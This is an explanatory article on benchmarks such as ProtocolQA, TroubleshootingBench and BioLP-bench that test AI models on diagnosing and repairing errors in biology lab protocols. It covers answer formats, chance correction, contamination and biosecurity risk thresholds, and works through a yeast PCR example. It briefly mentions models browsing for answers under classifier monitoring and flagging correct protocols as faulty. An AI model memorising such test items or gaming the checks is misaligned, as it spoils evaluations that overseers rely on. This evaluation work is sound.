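# Tests of AI models on biology protocol errors, and how far error rates have fallen

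## What a protocol error is and how a model can be tested on it

A laboratory protocol is written step-by-step instructions for an experiment, including materials, amounts, times and temperatures. Some protocols are long. *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* gives the example of a method for studying proteins bound to DNA, which has 90 steps and needs more than 30 reagents and 10 devices. A mistake in a single step can ruin the result. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have tested whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do part of this work by finding, explaining and fixing mistakes in protocols.

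Even a protocol without mistakes usually leaves things out. *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences* (Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho, 2018) examined 530 protocols and drew up a checklist of 17 elements, from the organism and the catalogue numbers of reagents to the ordered steps and their timing. It found instructions such as storing samples "at room temperature" until the next step, with no temperature in degrees and no duration. In official pharmacopoeias, room temperature can be anything from 15 to 25 °C. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that when scientists tried to repeat published cancer experiments, the original papers often lacked the information needed to design a protocol. Experienced researchers fill many such gaps with tacit knowledge, which they learn at the bench and seldom write down.

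### An example: copying a yeast gene

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. The reaction tube holds the DNA to copy, an enzyme called a polymerase, the building blocks of DNA (nucleotides), and two primers, short pieces of DNA that attach at either end of the stretch. A machine heats the tube to separate the two DNA strands, cools it so that the primers can attach (annealing), and warms it again while the enzyme builds the new strands. Each cycle at best doubles the number of copies. The short protocol below follows *Polymerase Chain Reaction* (2012), a guide for students, and copies GAL3, a yeast gene involved in using the sugar galactose.

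1. In a tube on ice, mix 5 µl (microlitres) of ten-times-concentrated buffer without magnesium, 1 µl of nucleotides, 8 µl of 25 mM (millimolar) magnesium chloride, 1 µl of each primer, 1 µl of yeast DNA and 0.5 µl of Taq polymerase, with sterile water to make 50 µl.
2. Heat to 95 °C for 1 minute.
3. Run 30 cycles of 95 °C for 30 seconds, 61 °C for 30 seconds and 72 °C for 1 minute.
4. Keep at 72 °C for 5 minutes, then cool to 4 °C.
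5. Separate the DNA by size on a gel, stain it, and look for one band at 2,098 base pairs.

The polymerase cannot work without magnesium. In the guide's experiment, no band appeared below 2.5 mM, and 4.0 mM worked best, which is the concentration 8 µl provides (25 mM × 8 µl / 50 µl = 4.0 mM). Too much magnesium lets primers attach in the wrong places. The annealing temperature involves a similar compromise. *Exponential Megapriming PCR (EMP) Cloning* gives the usual rule, which is to lower it if there is too little product and raise it if unwanted bands appear.

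The settings also depend on each other, so judging one value in a protocol requires looking at the others. Another run from the guide used a lower annealing temperature of 58 °C, a copying step of 90 seconds, and more cycles (35). The clean band became a smear of fragments, and less magnesium was enough to produce DNA. Because three settings changed at once, the run does not isolate the effect of temperature.

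### Kinds of error

Most tests rely on planted errors, which are mistakes that testers deliberately put into a correct protocol. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted planted errors into four kinds in *LabCompiler*, their paper on a system that turns protocols into work for laboratory robots and people. The table gives one of their examples of each kind and a counterpart in the PCR protocol.

| Kind of error | Example from Li and colleagues | Counterpart in PCR |
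|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter or reagent | Incubate at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | Add 0.8 µl of magnesium chloride instead of 8 µl |
| Missing step | No step to stop the labelling reaction before washing the cells | No polymerase added |
| Inconsistency between steps | Prepare one number of samples, then use reagents for another | Mix reagents for 10 tubes, then fill 16 |
| Ambiguity | "An appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 µl of a named one | "Anneal at a suitable temperature" |

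*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained to check protocols, classifies errors differently, using four categories: unsuitable actions, unsuitable materials, invalid conditions, and steps whose prerequisites were not met earlier in the protocol.

Some protocol errors do more damage than others. For *BioPlanner* (2023), a laboratory scientist checked protocols that a language model had rewritten as pseudocode. The most common error was a number without its unit, but a competent scientist could usually have carried on despite it. Missing details about a technique or the contents of a material caused more serious problems.

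A protocol can also differ from a reference version and still be valid, as Shao and colleagues point out. In the yeast experiment, for example, the enzyme's manufacturer recommended 1.5 mM magnesium, a concentration that gave no band. Someone checking the protocol against the manufacturer's leaflet would have marked the working value as the mistake. Whether a departure is an error depends on its effect on the experiment, given everything else in the protocol, and test authors usually have to judge that effect without running the experiment.

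### Four abilities

Suppose a test author changes the 8 µl of magnesium chloride in the PCR protocol to 0.8 µl. The concentration falls to 0.4 mM, and the reaction will produce nothing. This error can be used to test three abilities, and the same experiment can be used to test a fourth.

To explain a failure, the model receives the altered protocol and a description of the result, such as a gel with no band, and has to name the cause. The result is a substantial clue, because an empty gel suggests a missing ingredient or conditions that are too strict, while a smear suggests conditions that are too lax. ProtocolQA, the best-known test of protocol troubleshooting, has this design. According to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote questions for ProtocolQA's successor by changing something in a real protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment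 would clearly fail. They then described the failure and asked for the error behind it.

Someone who checks a protocol before using it has to find any mistake without a hint. A model given the same task sees only the text. It has to calculate the 0.4 mM from the volumes and recognise that PCR normally needs 0.5 to 5.0 mM. It also has to leave harmless changes alone, such as copying at 74 °C instead of 72 °C, since Taq polymerase works well from 70 to 80 °C. BioLP-bench, a test from 2024, sets this task. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, describes it as identifying the mistake that would make the experiment fail while ignoring benign changes. A model can easily call a protocol faulty without good reason, so false alarms need counting too. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, the model GPT-6-luna flagged about 43% of the correct protocols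 as faulty.

A model can diagnose an error correctly and still fail to repair it. For example, it might correctly report that there is too little magnesium but prescribe 3 µl, which gives the manufacturer's 1.5 mM, and the gel would still be empty. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues scored naming the error and repairing it separately. When a step was deleted, GPT-5.6 Sol named the type of error in 79.6% of protocols but earned only 39.0 points out of 100 for its repairs.

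To test whether a model can write a protocol without mistakes, testers give it only a request, here to copy GAL3 from yeast DNA. Nobody has planted an error, so there is no known location to check. The model must get every value right and include every step. It could reasonably choose 1.5 mM magnesium, and an expert reading the protocol might well approve. Only a wet lab, where people do physical experiments with cells, DNA or chemicals, would reveal the problem with that value.

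These abilities overlap, but a score on one does not measure another. For example, a model that is good at explaining why a protocol failed may still write protocols that fail.

### Answer formats

Multiple choice is the simplest format to mark. Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, the announcement of the test collection that includes ProtocolQA, explained that the developers used it throughout because, for most categories, they did not trust models to grade free-text answers reliably. Rodriques also warned that a model can beat chance by eliminating implausible options and guessing among the rest. With four options, a model that can rule out two wrong ones has a 50% chance of guessing the right answer. Skipping questions can also make a model look better than it is. On a set of DNA-cloning questions in LAB-Bench, some models beat chance on precision, the share of attempted questions answered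 correctly, by skipping the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones.

A multiple-response question lists several statements, and the model gets the mark only if it selects all the true ones and no others. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with viruses, uses this format. Four statements allow 16 combinations, so blind guessing succeeds about 6% of the time. Even a model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

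Open-ended questions offer no options, so a blind guess rarely earns points. To mark the written answers, test developers supply either a reference answer or a rubric, a list of weighted points that a good answer must contain. For the PCR example, a rubric might give two points for identifying the lack of magnesium, one for the correct volume and one for explaining that the polymerase needs it. Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a second language model, the model grader, often does it. Li and colleagues used two model graders, which gave each repair 0, 1 or 2 points against the reference, and had experts score 30% of the responses to check agreement.

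Open-ended questions still allow guessing. A model can list magnesium, primers, temperature and old enzyme, and may get credit if one of them is right. Laurent and colleagues found that models tend to suggest several changes by default, so their questions end with a request for a single important error. A lenient grader also inflates scores. If it accepts one wrong answer in ten, a model with no correct answers scores 10%.

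### Accuracy, error rate and chance

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and the error rate is one minus accuracy. Many tests count a refusal to answer as a wrong answer. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for questions with four options.

Scores from different formats are hard to compare until the guesses have come out of them. Suppose a model can really answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Its accuracy *a* is then

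a = k + (1 − k) × c

and solving for *k* gives the chance correction:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

For a model with 53% accuracy on four-option questions, this is (0.53 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.28 / 0.75, or about 37%. A model at chance level gets zero and a perfect one gets 100%. The same 53% is worth very different amounts in other formats:

| Format | Chance level | 53% accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
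| Yes or no | 50% | 6% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | 37% |
| Multiple response, four statements | about 6% | about 50% |
| Open-ended | close to 0% | about 53% |

In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked ten models a yes-or-no question, whether protocol steps contained an error. The best model reached 65% accuracy, or about 30% after correcting for guessing. GPT-4-turbo caught only 16% of the errors but still scored 56%, because it judged almost every item correct and about half of them were.

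The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If a model can eliminate some of the options, its corrected score is still too high. On a single test, the correction does not affect the relative fall in error rates, because the corrected error rate is (1 − a) / (1 − c) and the denominator is the same for every model. If the raw error rate halves from 47% to 23.5%, the corrected one also halves, from about 63% to 31%.

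### Why biologists and biosecurity specialists both use these tests

Good advice before or after a failed experiment saves biologists time and materials. FutureHouse, the research organisation that released LAB-Bench, wants to automate scientific research, and Rodriques said that human-level performance on its tests was necessary but not sufficient for a valuable scientific assistant.

Biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous organisms, have a different reason to look at the same scores. Help with a failed reaction is useful to a student and to someone who means harm, and the question may not reveal which of them is asking. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant therefore places an open-ended version of ProtocolQA and other troubleshooting tests under biological and chemical risks. For TroubleshootingBench, a test built around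 tacit knowledge, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets the 80th-percentile score of human experts as an indicative threshold for models.

Under a threshold like that, a model's mistakes in effect count as an obstacle to misuse, because an untrained person cannot safely depend on advice that is often wrong. The obstacle is accidental, and it shrinks as models get better at helping legitimate researchers.

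## Explaining a failed experiment: ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench

In both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, a model is given a protocol containing a mistake and a description of the bad result, and must identify what to change. OpenAI uses the two tests to help decide which safeguards a new model needs. Scores depend a good deal on the answer format and on whether the model could have seen the correct protocol before.

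### Writing a troubleshooting question

In ProtocolQA, the question writer changes or deletes one step of a working protocol and then works out how the experiment would turn out. The results are hypothetical, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. Nobody has to run the faulty version, so the results depend on the writer's understanding of what the mistake would do.

In the yeast PCR example, where the magnesium chloride is cut from 8 µl to 0.8 µl, the writer might report that the gel shows no band at 2,098 base pairs, although the size markers beside it look normal. If the description left out the markers, bad staining would explain the empty gel just as well as a failed reaction. A good description rules out such alternatives without giving away the answer, which is probably the hardest part of writing one.

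A multiple-choice question also needs wrong options, known as distractors. Here the writer could ask which change would produce the missing band:

- A. Raise the magnesium chloride from 0.8 µl to 8 µl.
- B. Raise the annealing temperature from 61 °C to 70 °C.
- C. Cut the number of cycles from 30 to 15.
- D. Lengthen the copying step from 1 minute to 2 minutes.
- E. Keep the tube at 4 °C overnight before running the gel.

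The answer is A, but a model can rule out three of the five options without noticing the magnesium. The gel was empty, so the right change should yield more DNA. Option B makes it harder for the primers to attach, C produces fewer copies, and E doesn't help the reaction. A model that then guesses between A and D has a 50% chance of being right.

The options also help a model that never guesses. Option A mentions magnesium, which prompts the model to check the amount, while a student with a real empty gel gets no such hint.

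### ProtocolQA at its launch

FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024, with 2,457 questions in eight categories. Most science tests at the time measured knowledge, but FutureHouse designed this one to test whether models could do research tasks such as searching the literature, reading figures and handling DNA sequences. The ProtocolQA category covers laboratory protocols and has 108 public questions.

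Rodriques reported that the human experts who took the test could use the internet and any other tool except AI chatbots. They got 79% of ProtocolQA right. Seven models from that period scored between 37% and 53% on the public questions, according to Li and colleagues. FutureHouse had tested the models without tools, which put them at a disadvantage in some parts of LAB-Bench. But ProtocolQA does not require tools, so the lack of tools does not explain the gap.

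Models could also decline to answer. LAB-Bench therefore has three measures: coverage (the share of questions attempted), precision (the share of attempted questions answered correctly) and accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly). Skipping a question earns nothing, while guessing blindly earns a point about one time in five. The 20% chance level comes from *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 blog post by Luca Righetti about OpenAI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The last column of the table adds the points each test-taker could have expected from guessing on every skipped question.

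| | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy with blind guesses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 91% | 87% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 56% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 62% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 66% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62% | 59% | 37% | 45% |

With the guesses added, the range for all seven models narrows from 37–53% to 45–55%, and GPT-4o loses its lead. So the models' original scores differed partly because some models were more willing to guess. The experts score far higher than the models with or without the added guesses.

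In September 2024 OpenAI launched o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 81% on ProtocolQA, which brought it about level with the human experts. Righetti pointed out that OpenAI's report gave the model's score without mentioning the experts'. OpenAI had cited ProtocolQA and two other multiple-choice tests as evidence that o1-preview could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. Righetti objected that an easy test can support such a claim only if the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA is easier than helping a beginner at the bench, so a low score would have been reassuring, but an expert-level score left the question open.

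### What changes without the options

Rodriques had recommended checking multiple-choice results by letting models answer freely and grading the answers by hand. OpenAI soon did something similar for its *o1 System Card* (2024), but used a model to grade the answers. The company rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short answers, and recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to take the new version.

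The median scientist scored 42%. Every model OpenAI tested did worse, including o1-preview, which had scored 81% when the questions were multiple choice. Its score fell by at least 39 points, even though the questions were about the same kind of faulty protocol.

Blind guessing explains little of this drop. Correcting for a 20% chance level lowers 81% to (0.81 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 76%. The remaining drop of at least 34 points must come from stricter marking or from losing the answer options, which help a model with partial knowledge. Human scores also fell, from 79% to a median of 42%, which suggests that the options had helped people too. The size of the human drop is only a rough guide, because different people took the two versions under different conditions.

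When a question comes with multiple-choice answers, the model only has to recognise a good fix. Without them, it has to go through the protocol, decide which of the many values and steps could have produced the result, and propose a change that works. This is much closer to what a scientist has to do after an experiment fails.

Free answers can be hard to mark. In the PCR example, "Add more magnesium" identifies the cause but gives no amount, so someone who follows it could add another 0.8 µl and get a second empty gel. OpenAI used GPT-4o to mark the answers, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o had scored eight points below o1 on the test. Marking is easier than answering because the marker can compare the answer with a known fix, but judging a borderline answer still takes some understanding of the experiment.

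#### A human score with two names

OpenAI also reports a higher human benchmark for the open-ended version, but its figure and description vary. The o1 system card gives an expert "consensus" of 57%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which again refers to 19 scientists, gives a consensus of 54%, as does OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe the same 54% as the 80th percentile of expert accuracy.

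The difference between 57% and 54% is about three questions out of 108, which hardly matters. It matters more whether the score is labeled a consensus or an 80th percentile. A consensus score pools the experts. On another of OpenAI's tests, a multiple-choice set about tacit knowledge, it is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. An 80th percentile is an individual's score, roughly that of the fourth best among 19 people. On the tacit-knowledge set, the consensus score was 80%, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%.

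The percentile is perhaps the likelier meaning, because it is hard to see how anyone would pick the most common of 19 free-text answers. If so, a model that scores above 54% has beaten most of the individual scientists, but not the score they could have achieved by working together.

In August 2025, all the models in the gpt-oss comparison still scored below both this benchmark and the median expert. In 2026, every model that OpenAI compared with GPT-5.5 Instant still scored under 54%.

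A score labeled only "ProtocolQA" can therefore mean different things. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* used 82 multiple-choice questions, while Li and colleagues used 108. Even the same model can get different results in the same format. OpenAI measured GPT-4o at 57% on multiple choice, four percentage points above the launch figure.

### ProtocolQA2

By 2026 several models had passed the human experts' score of 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, so it could no longer measure how far they exceeded the experts. LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, including 125 in ProtocolQA2.

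Laurent and colleagues kept the basic design but chose longer and more complex protocols. The added length makes the faulty step harder to find, since a blind guess is right one time in ten in a 10-step protocol but one time in ninety in a 90-step one. In some tasks, the model has to find the error in an altered copy of a published document, such as a PDF. The protocols come from protocols.io, a public website where scientists share methods, from the structured methods sections of Cell Press journals, and from the question writers' own laboratories. Some of the writers' own protocols had never been published.

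The rule that a model may name only one error can understate how useful the model is. Scientists often work through several possible causes in order of likelihood, so a model whose second guess is correct could be quite useful to them. Under the rule, it scores zero, the same as a model whose guesses are all wrong.

Laurent and colleagues chart each model's ProtocolQA2 score with and without web search and code, but give no percentages for it in their text. They do report that accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. That range spans the models and all the broad families of tasks that the two collections share, including literature research and molecular biology, so it is not specific to protocols. Several of those families changed in ways that have little to do with troubleshooting. In some literature tasks, for example, the model now has to find the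 right paper before it can read the figure in question.

The drop also does not mean that any model got worse, since each one took a new and harder set of questions. If protocols followed the general pattern, a model that scored 80% on the old protocol questions would score between 34% and 54% on the new ones. That range is wide, and it does not separate the effects of the longer protocols, the missing options and the single permitted answer.

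### Contamination

The public ProtocolQA questions have been online since July 2024, and the protocols they are based on have been online for longer. A model may have been trained on either. This contamination can raise its score without improving its ability to troubleshoot.

FutureHouse kept 20% of LAB-Bench private to help detect memorisation. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably memorised some of the public ones. This check is weak for ProtocolQA, which has only about 27 private questions if the split was the same in every category. A model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on so few questions by chance, so the check would reveal only heavy memorisation.

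Keeping the questions private also does not show whether a model already knows the original protocols, as long as those protocols are public. For example, a model that has read the student guide from which the yeast PCR comes may remember that the recipe calls for 8 µl of magnesium chloride. It can then tell that 0.8 µl is wrong by comparing the question with the recipe, without knowing what magnesium does or looking at the description of the gel.

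Web access makes the comparison even easier. When OpenAI tests models that can browse, it blocks protocols.io and other sites that could hold the answers. A classifier also checks the browsing records for signs of cheating, and staff review the runs it flags. These measures cannot remove what a model learned in training.

### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench in August 2025 to avoid this problem. It was one of the changes OpenAI made after outside reviewers examined its safety testing of the gpt-oss models.

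The protocols come from scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering. Each wrote down procedures that they had personally used in the laboratory and that could not be found online, including all the equipment and reagents. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change several steps significantly. For each protocol, the scientist wrote three questions, each describing how the experiment would fail if someone carried out a step badly. OpenAI received more than 100 protocols and kept 52 after other experts reviewed them, which gives 156 questions.

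The errors also differ from those in ProtocolQA. Many concern tacit knowledge about physical work, such as how to homogenise a tissue sample (break it up into an even mixture). A comparable mistake in PCR would be to thaw the magnesium chloride and use it without mixing. Freezing can leave the solution weaker in one part of the tube than in another, so 8 µl may contain too little magnesium. Checking the recipe against the published version would not reveal this mistake, because the volume is correct.

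Changing several steps of a published protocol protects less against memorisation than using an unpublished one. A model may still recognise the source and recall the unchanged steps, but it cannot reliably find the error by looking for differences from the original, because some of the changes are harmless.

#### The 36.4% threshold

Twelve PhD experts who had not written the questions answered one per protocol, and OpenAI tests models on the same 52 questions. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, or about 19 questions, which is roughly the third-best score among 12 people. When OpenAI introduced the test, its model o3 did best, but no model reached the 36.4% threshold. GPT-5.5 Instant also fell below it in 2026.

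Refusals do not seem to explain the low scores. Wallace and colleagues saw many refusals on only one of their main biology tests, which asked openly about biological threats.

A model that reached the 36% threshold would still get about 64% of the questions wrong. OpenAI chose the threshold as a sign that a model is approaching the level of a good specialist, but reaching it does not mean the model's advice is dependable. With 52 questions, a score near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so narrowly passing or failing means little.

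People with PhDs probably did so badly partly because the protocols span four fields, and years of work with proteins may be of little help with someone else's method for growing bacteria. Some questions may also have more than one defensible answer, even after review. Effort could be a factor too. Rodriques reported that some of FutureHouse's experts had not thought the hardest LAB-Bench questions worth their time, and warned that a "human baseline" may stop being meaningful on very hard tests.

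The human scores also help to judge how much contamination matters. If 54% is indeed the 80th percentile on open-ended ProtocolQA, the human score at that percentile was almost 18 points lower on TroubleshootingBench, at 36.4%. TroubleshootingBench is harder, so a model could score lower on it even without contamination in ProtocolQA. Only a model whose score fell by clearly more than the experts' would give reason to suspect that it had relied on published protocols.

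### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

All these tests depend on invented errors. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) raised two objections to ProtocolQA on this account. They said it is unclear how well artificial errors reflect the errors people really make. They also said it is unclear what the test measures, since the correct protocols are public and someone who wanted to misuse them could read the correct version.

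#### Evidence from students' protocols

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on the first objection. Besides their 2,000 protocols with planted errors, they collected 259 protocols with natural errors from teams in iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Experts found the main error in each of these and wrote a correction. Unlike ProtocolQA, the task was to find and repair the error without a description of the result, but it allows a direct comparison of planted and natural errors.

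DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the correct type of error in 50.8% of the protocols with planted errors and 43.6% of those with natural ones. Its repairs scored 35.9 points out of 100 on planted errors and 39.5 on natural ones. On this evidence, natural errors are somewhat harder to classify but no harder to fix.

A second result from the same work is more telling. Li and colleagues built their LabCompiler system on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gave one version of it a memory of lessons from 400 planted errors. If planted errors were a poor imitation, these lessons should have helped little with natural ones. In fact they helped more:

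| LabCompiler | Without the lessons | With the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors: type named correctly | 66.9% | 77.6% |
| Natural errors: type named correctly | 54.4% | 76.8% |
| Planted errors: repair score | 46.9 | 54.0 |
| Natural errors: repair score | 45.8 | 55.5 |

This weakens the objection, at least for mistakes in the text of a protocol. But the experts kept only protocols with one clear main error and a correction they could defend, which excluded messier cases. They sorted these natural errors into the same four types that Li and colleagues had used for the planted ones. They also found the errors by reading, so any that become visible only at the bench are missing. And students may make different mistakes from professionals.

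#### Failures that the design leaves out

Planted errors are unrealistic in ways that this comparison could not detect. OpenAI describes the errors in ProtocolQA as "egregious", and ProtocolQA2's question writers were told to choose errors with an unambiguous bad result. Many real failures are less clear. A faint band, or an experiment that works one day and fails another, would make a poor test question because nobody could be sure of the answer.

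The model can also assume that there is exactly one mistake. In a laboratory, a failure may have two causes, or the protocol may be correct and someone used an old enzyme or skipped a step. TroubleshootingBench comes closer to this situation because its questions cover badly executed steps. Its writers had also used the procedures themselves, so they had a better idea of what tends to go wrong, but they still made up the failures. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, 2026) instead builds its tasks from changes that scientists had actually made to published protocols.

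#### If the correct protocol is public

The second objection is strongest against the original ProtocolQA. Anyone who has copied a value wrongly can find the mistake by checking the source, without an AI model.

Many people with a failed experiment did follow the published instructions. In the yeast PCR, rereading the enzyme manufacturer's leaflet would not have helped, because its magnesium value was the problem. The person would have needed to know that low magnesium can leave a gel empty. A model can use the same kind of knowledge to answer a ProtocolQA question, but it may instead remember the original protocol, and the score does not show which it did.

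Some indirect evidence suggests that recalling a protocol is not enough to find the error planted in it. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA uses common published protocols, so models were probably trained on many of them. Yet models scored below 54% for well over a year. If recall were a reliable way to find the errors, scores should have been much higher, though recall may still have added some points.

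The later tests answer the objection to different degrees. OpenAI's open-ended version stops a browsing model from looking up the source on blocked sites, but it uses the same public protocols. ProtocolQA2 includes some unpublished protocols among many published ones, so a separate score for the unpublished ones would be more informative than the total. TroubleshootingBench answers the objection most fully, because neither a model nor a person with bad intentions can look up the exact procedure.

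None of these tests starts from a record of an experiment that failed. OpenAI tried something close to that in 2024, when it worked with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific on 50 questions about problems that virologists and molecular biologists had solved in their own careers. The o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 percentage points. But OpenAI gave these results less weight than those from its main tests, because the questions were open-ended and it could only mark answers against one ideal response. A scientist who gets an experiment working again often knows only that the last change helped, and another change might have worked as well. When question writers plant an error, they know what is wrong from the start, so answers are much easier to mark.

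## Finding and repairing a mistake without a hint: BioLP-bench and later tests

A researcher checking a protocol before an experiment has no failed result to reason from, only the written text, which may or may not contain a mistake. Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024) tests whether a model can find a mistake at this stage. Later benchmarks also test whether it can fix the mistake and recognize when a protocol is correct, and models have trouble with both. When testers deleted a step, Claude Opus 5 named the type of error in 78% of the protocols but earned only 39 points out of 100 for its repairs. In a different test, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged half of the correct protocols as faulty.

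### One fatal mistake among harmless changes

Each protocol in BioLP-bench contains one mistake that would make the experiment fail, plus other changes that don't affect the result, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The model reads the altered protocol and describes the mistake in its own words, and a model grader marks the answer. The protocols cover 11 techniques, including PCR, DNA sequencing and transfection (putting foreign DNA or RNA into cells).

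A version of the yeast PCR protocol in this style might contain four changes:

- 0.8 µl of magnesium chloride instead of 8 µl
- 2 minutes of initial heating instead of 1
- 32 cycles instead of 30
- a final temperature of 10 °C instead of 4 °C

Of the four changes, only the first would ruin the experiment. A model that remembers the published protocol may notice all four, but the protocol doesn't show which one matters. A model that picked one at random would be right 25% of the time. Without the three harmless changes, a model could find the mistake by spotting the only difference from the published protocol, without understanding PCR.

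The harmless changes also help identify models that object to anything unusual. Laboratories routinely adapt protocols, so a checker that did this would keep raising false alarms about details such as cycle numbers and storage temperatures. On BioLP-bench, a model gets no credit for an answer that blames one of these details instead of the real mistake.

This is only a partial test for false alarms. Every BioLP-bench protocol contains a fatal mistake, so the benchmark does not penalize a model for calling every protocol faulty. A full test would also need correct protocols.

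### Scores since 2024

Graduate students scored about 38% on BioLP-bench. Ivanov recruited them on a limited budget, whereas FutureHouse had used PhD-level scientists for ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o1-preview came close to the students' score in 2024, and some models have since passed it.

| Model | BioLP-bench score | Score published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.1% | 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 2024 |
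| o1-preview | 36% | 2024 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.6% | 2025 |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 37% | 2025 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5% | 2026 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9% | 2026 |
| Code World Model | 17.7% | 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 2026 |

The scores for Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of advanced models. The two Grok scores come from the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published by Grok's developer, xAI. xAI removed its safeguards for the test, so refusals probably don't explain the newer model's lower score.

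The scores published in 2026 are lower because they come from a different group of models, so they are not evidence that models in general got worse. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta tested its Code World Model against three other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of the four specialise in programming, and the three comparison models date from 2025.

They also give little idea of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a ProtocolQA score of 79% but no score for BioLP-bench, which appeared in the company's previous card.

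A model that scores above 38% has done better than the graduate students, which is a fairly modest achievement. xAI cautions that human scores like these probably underestimate specialists working on their own kind of experiment. Even Grok 4, the best model in the table, failed to identify the fatal mistake in 53% of the protocols.

### The disagreement with ProtocolQA

Ivanov noticed that BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA, which should measure similar skills, could give very different results for the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. The two models were almost equal on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BioLP-bench. Ivanov took this as a sign that the tests might not measure what people think they do.

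#### A harder test

BioLP-bench's greater difficulty does not seem to fully explain the two older models' low scores. Humans and o1-preview scored about half as high on BioLP-bench as on ProtocolQA, with humans falling from 79% to 38% and o1-preview from 81% to 36%. The older models scored well below the 24% and 27% that halving their ProtocolQA scores would give.

Halving is a poor way to model difficulty, though. A harder test usually lowers a weak candidate's score by a larger proportion than a strong one's, because the strong candidate knows more than the easier questions require. Odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, allow for this. The human odds fell by a factor of about six, from 79/21, or about 3.8, on ProtocolQA to 38/62, or about 0.61, on BioLP-bench. Dividing each model's ProtocolQA odds by the same factor gives the odds to expect on BioLP-bench if it were equally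 harder for everyone.

| Model | ProtocolQA | Expected on BioLP-bench | Actual on BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81% | 41% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 79% | 38% | 37% |
| Grok 4 | 76% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 16% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 13% | 7.1% |

The estimate is crude, partly because the two human groups had different levels of training. Correcting the ProtocolQA scores for guessing changes the expected values by less than three points. Still, the extra difficulty accounts for most of the drop. GPT-4o scored close to the estimate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored six points below it. Grok 4 is now the largest exception, at 13 points above the estimate.

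#### Too few questions

ProtocolQA has only 108 public questions, so the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is about five questions. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. GPT-4o could therefore have been much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the ProtocolQA scores showing it.

BioLP-bench gives more precise scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* has margins of two to three points, as expected from 750 to 800 separate answers. If the other developers used sets of similar size, chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the ten-point drop from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 Thinking. On ProtocolQA, Grok 4.1 Thinking beat Grok 4 by only about three questions.

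#### Different skills and habits

The remaining disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. ProtocolQA supplies a failed result and a list of possible fixes. A model may correctly attribute an empty gel to too little magnesium once the gel is described, yet never calculate the magnesium concentration when nothing draws attention to it. BioLP-bench rewards models that check every value unprompted.

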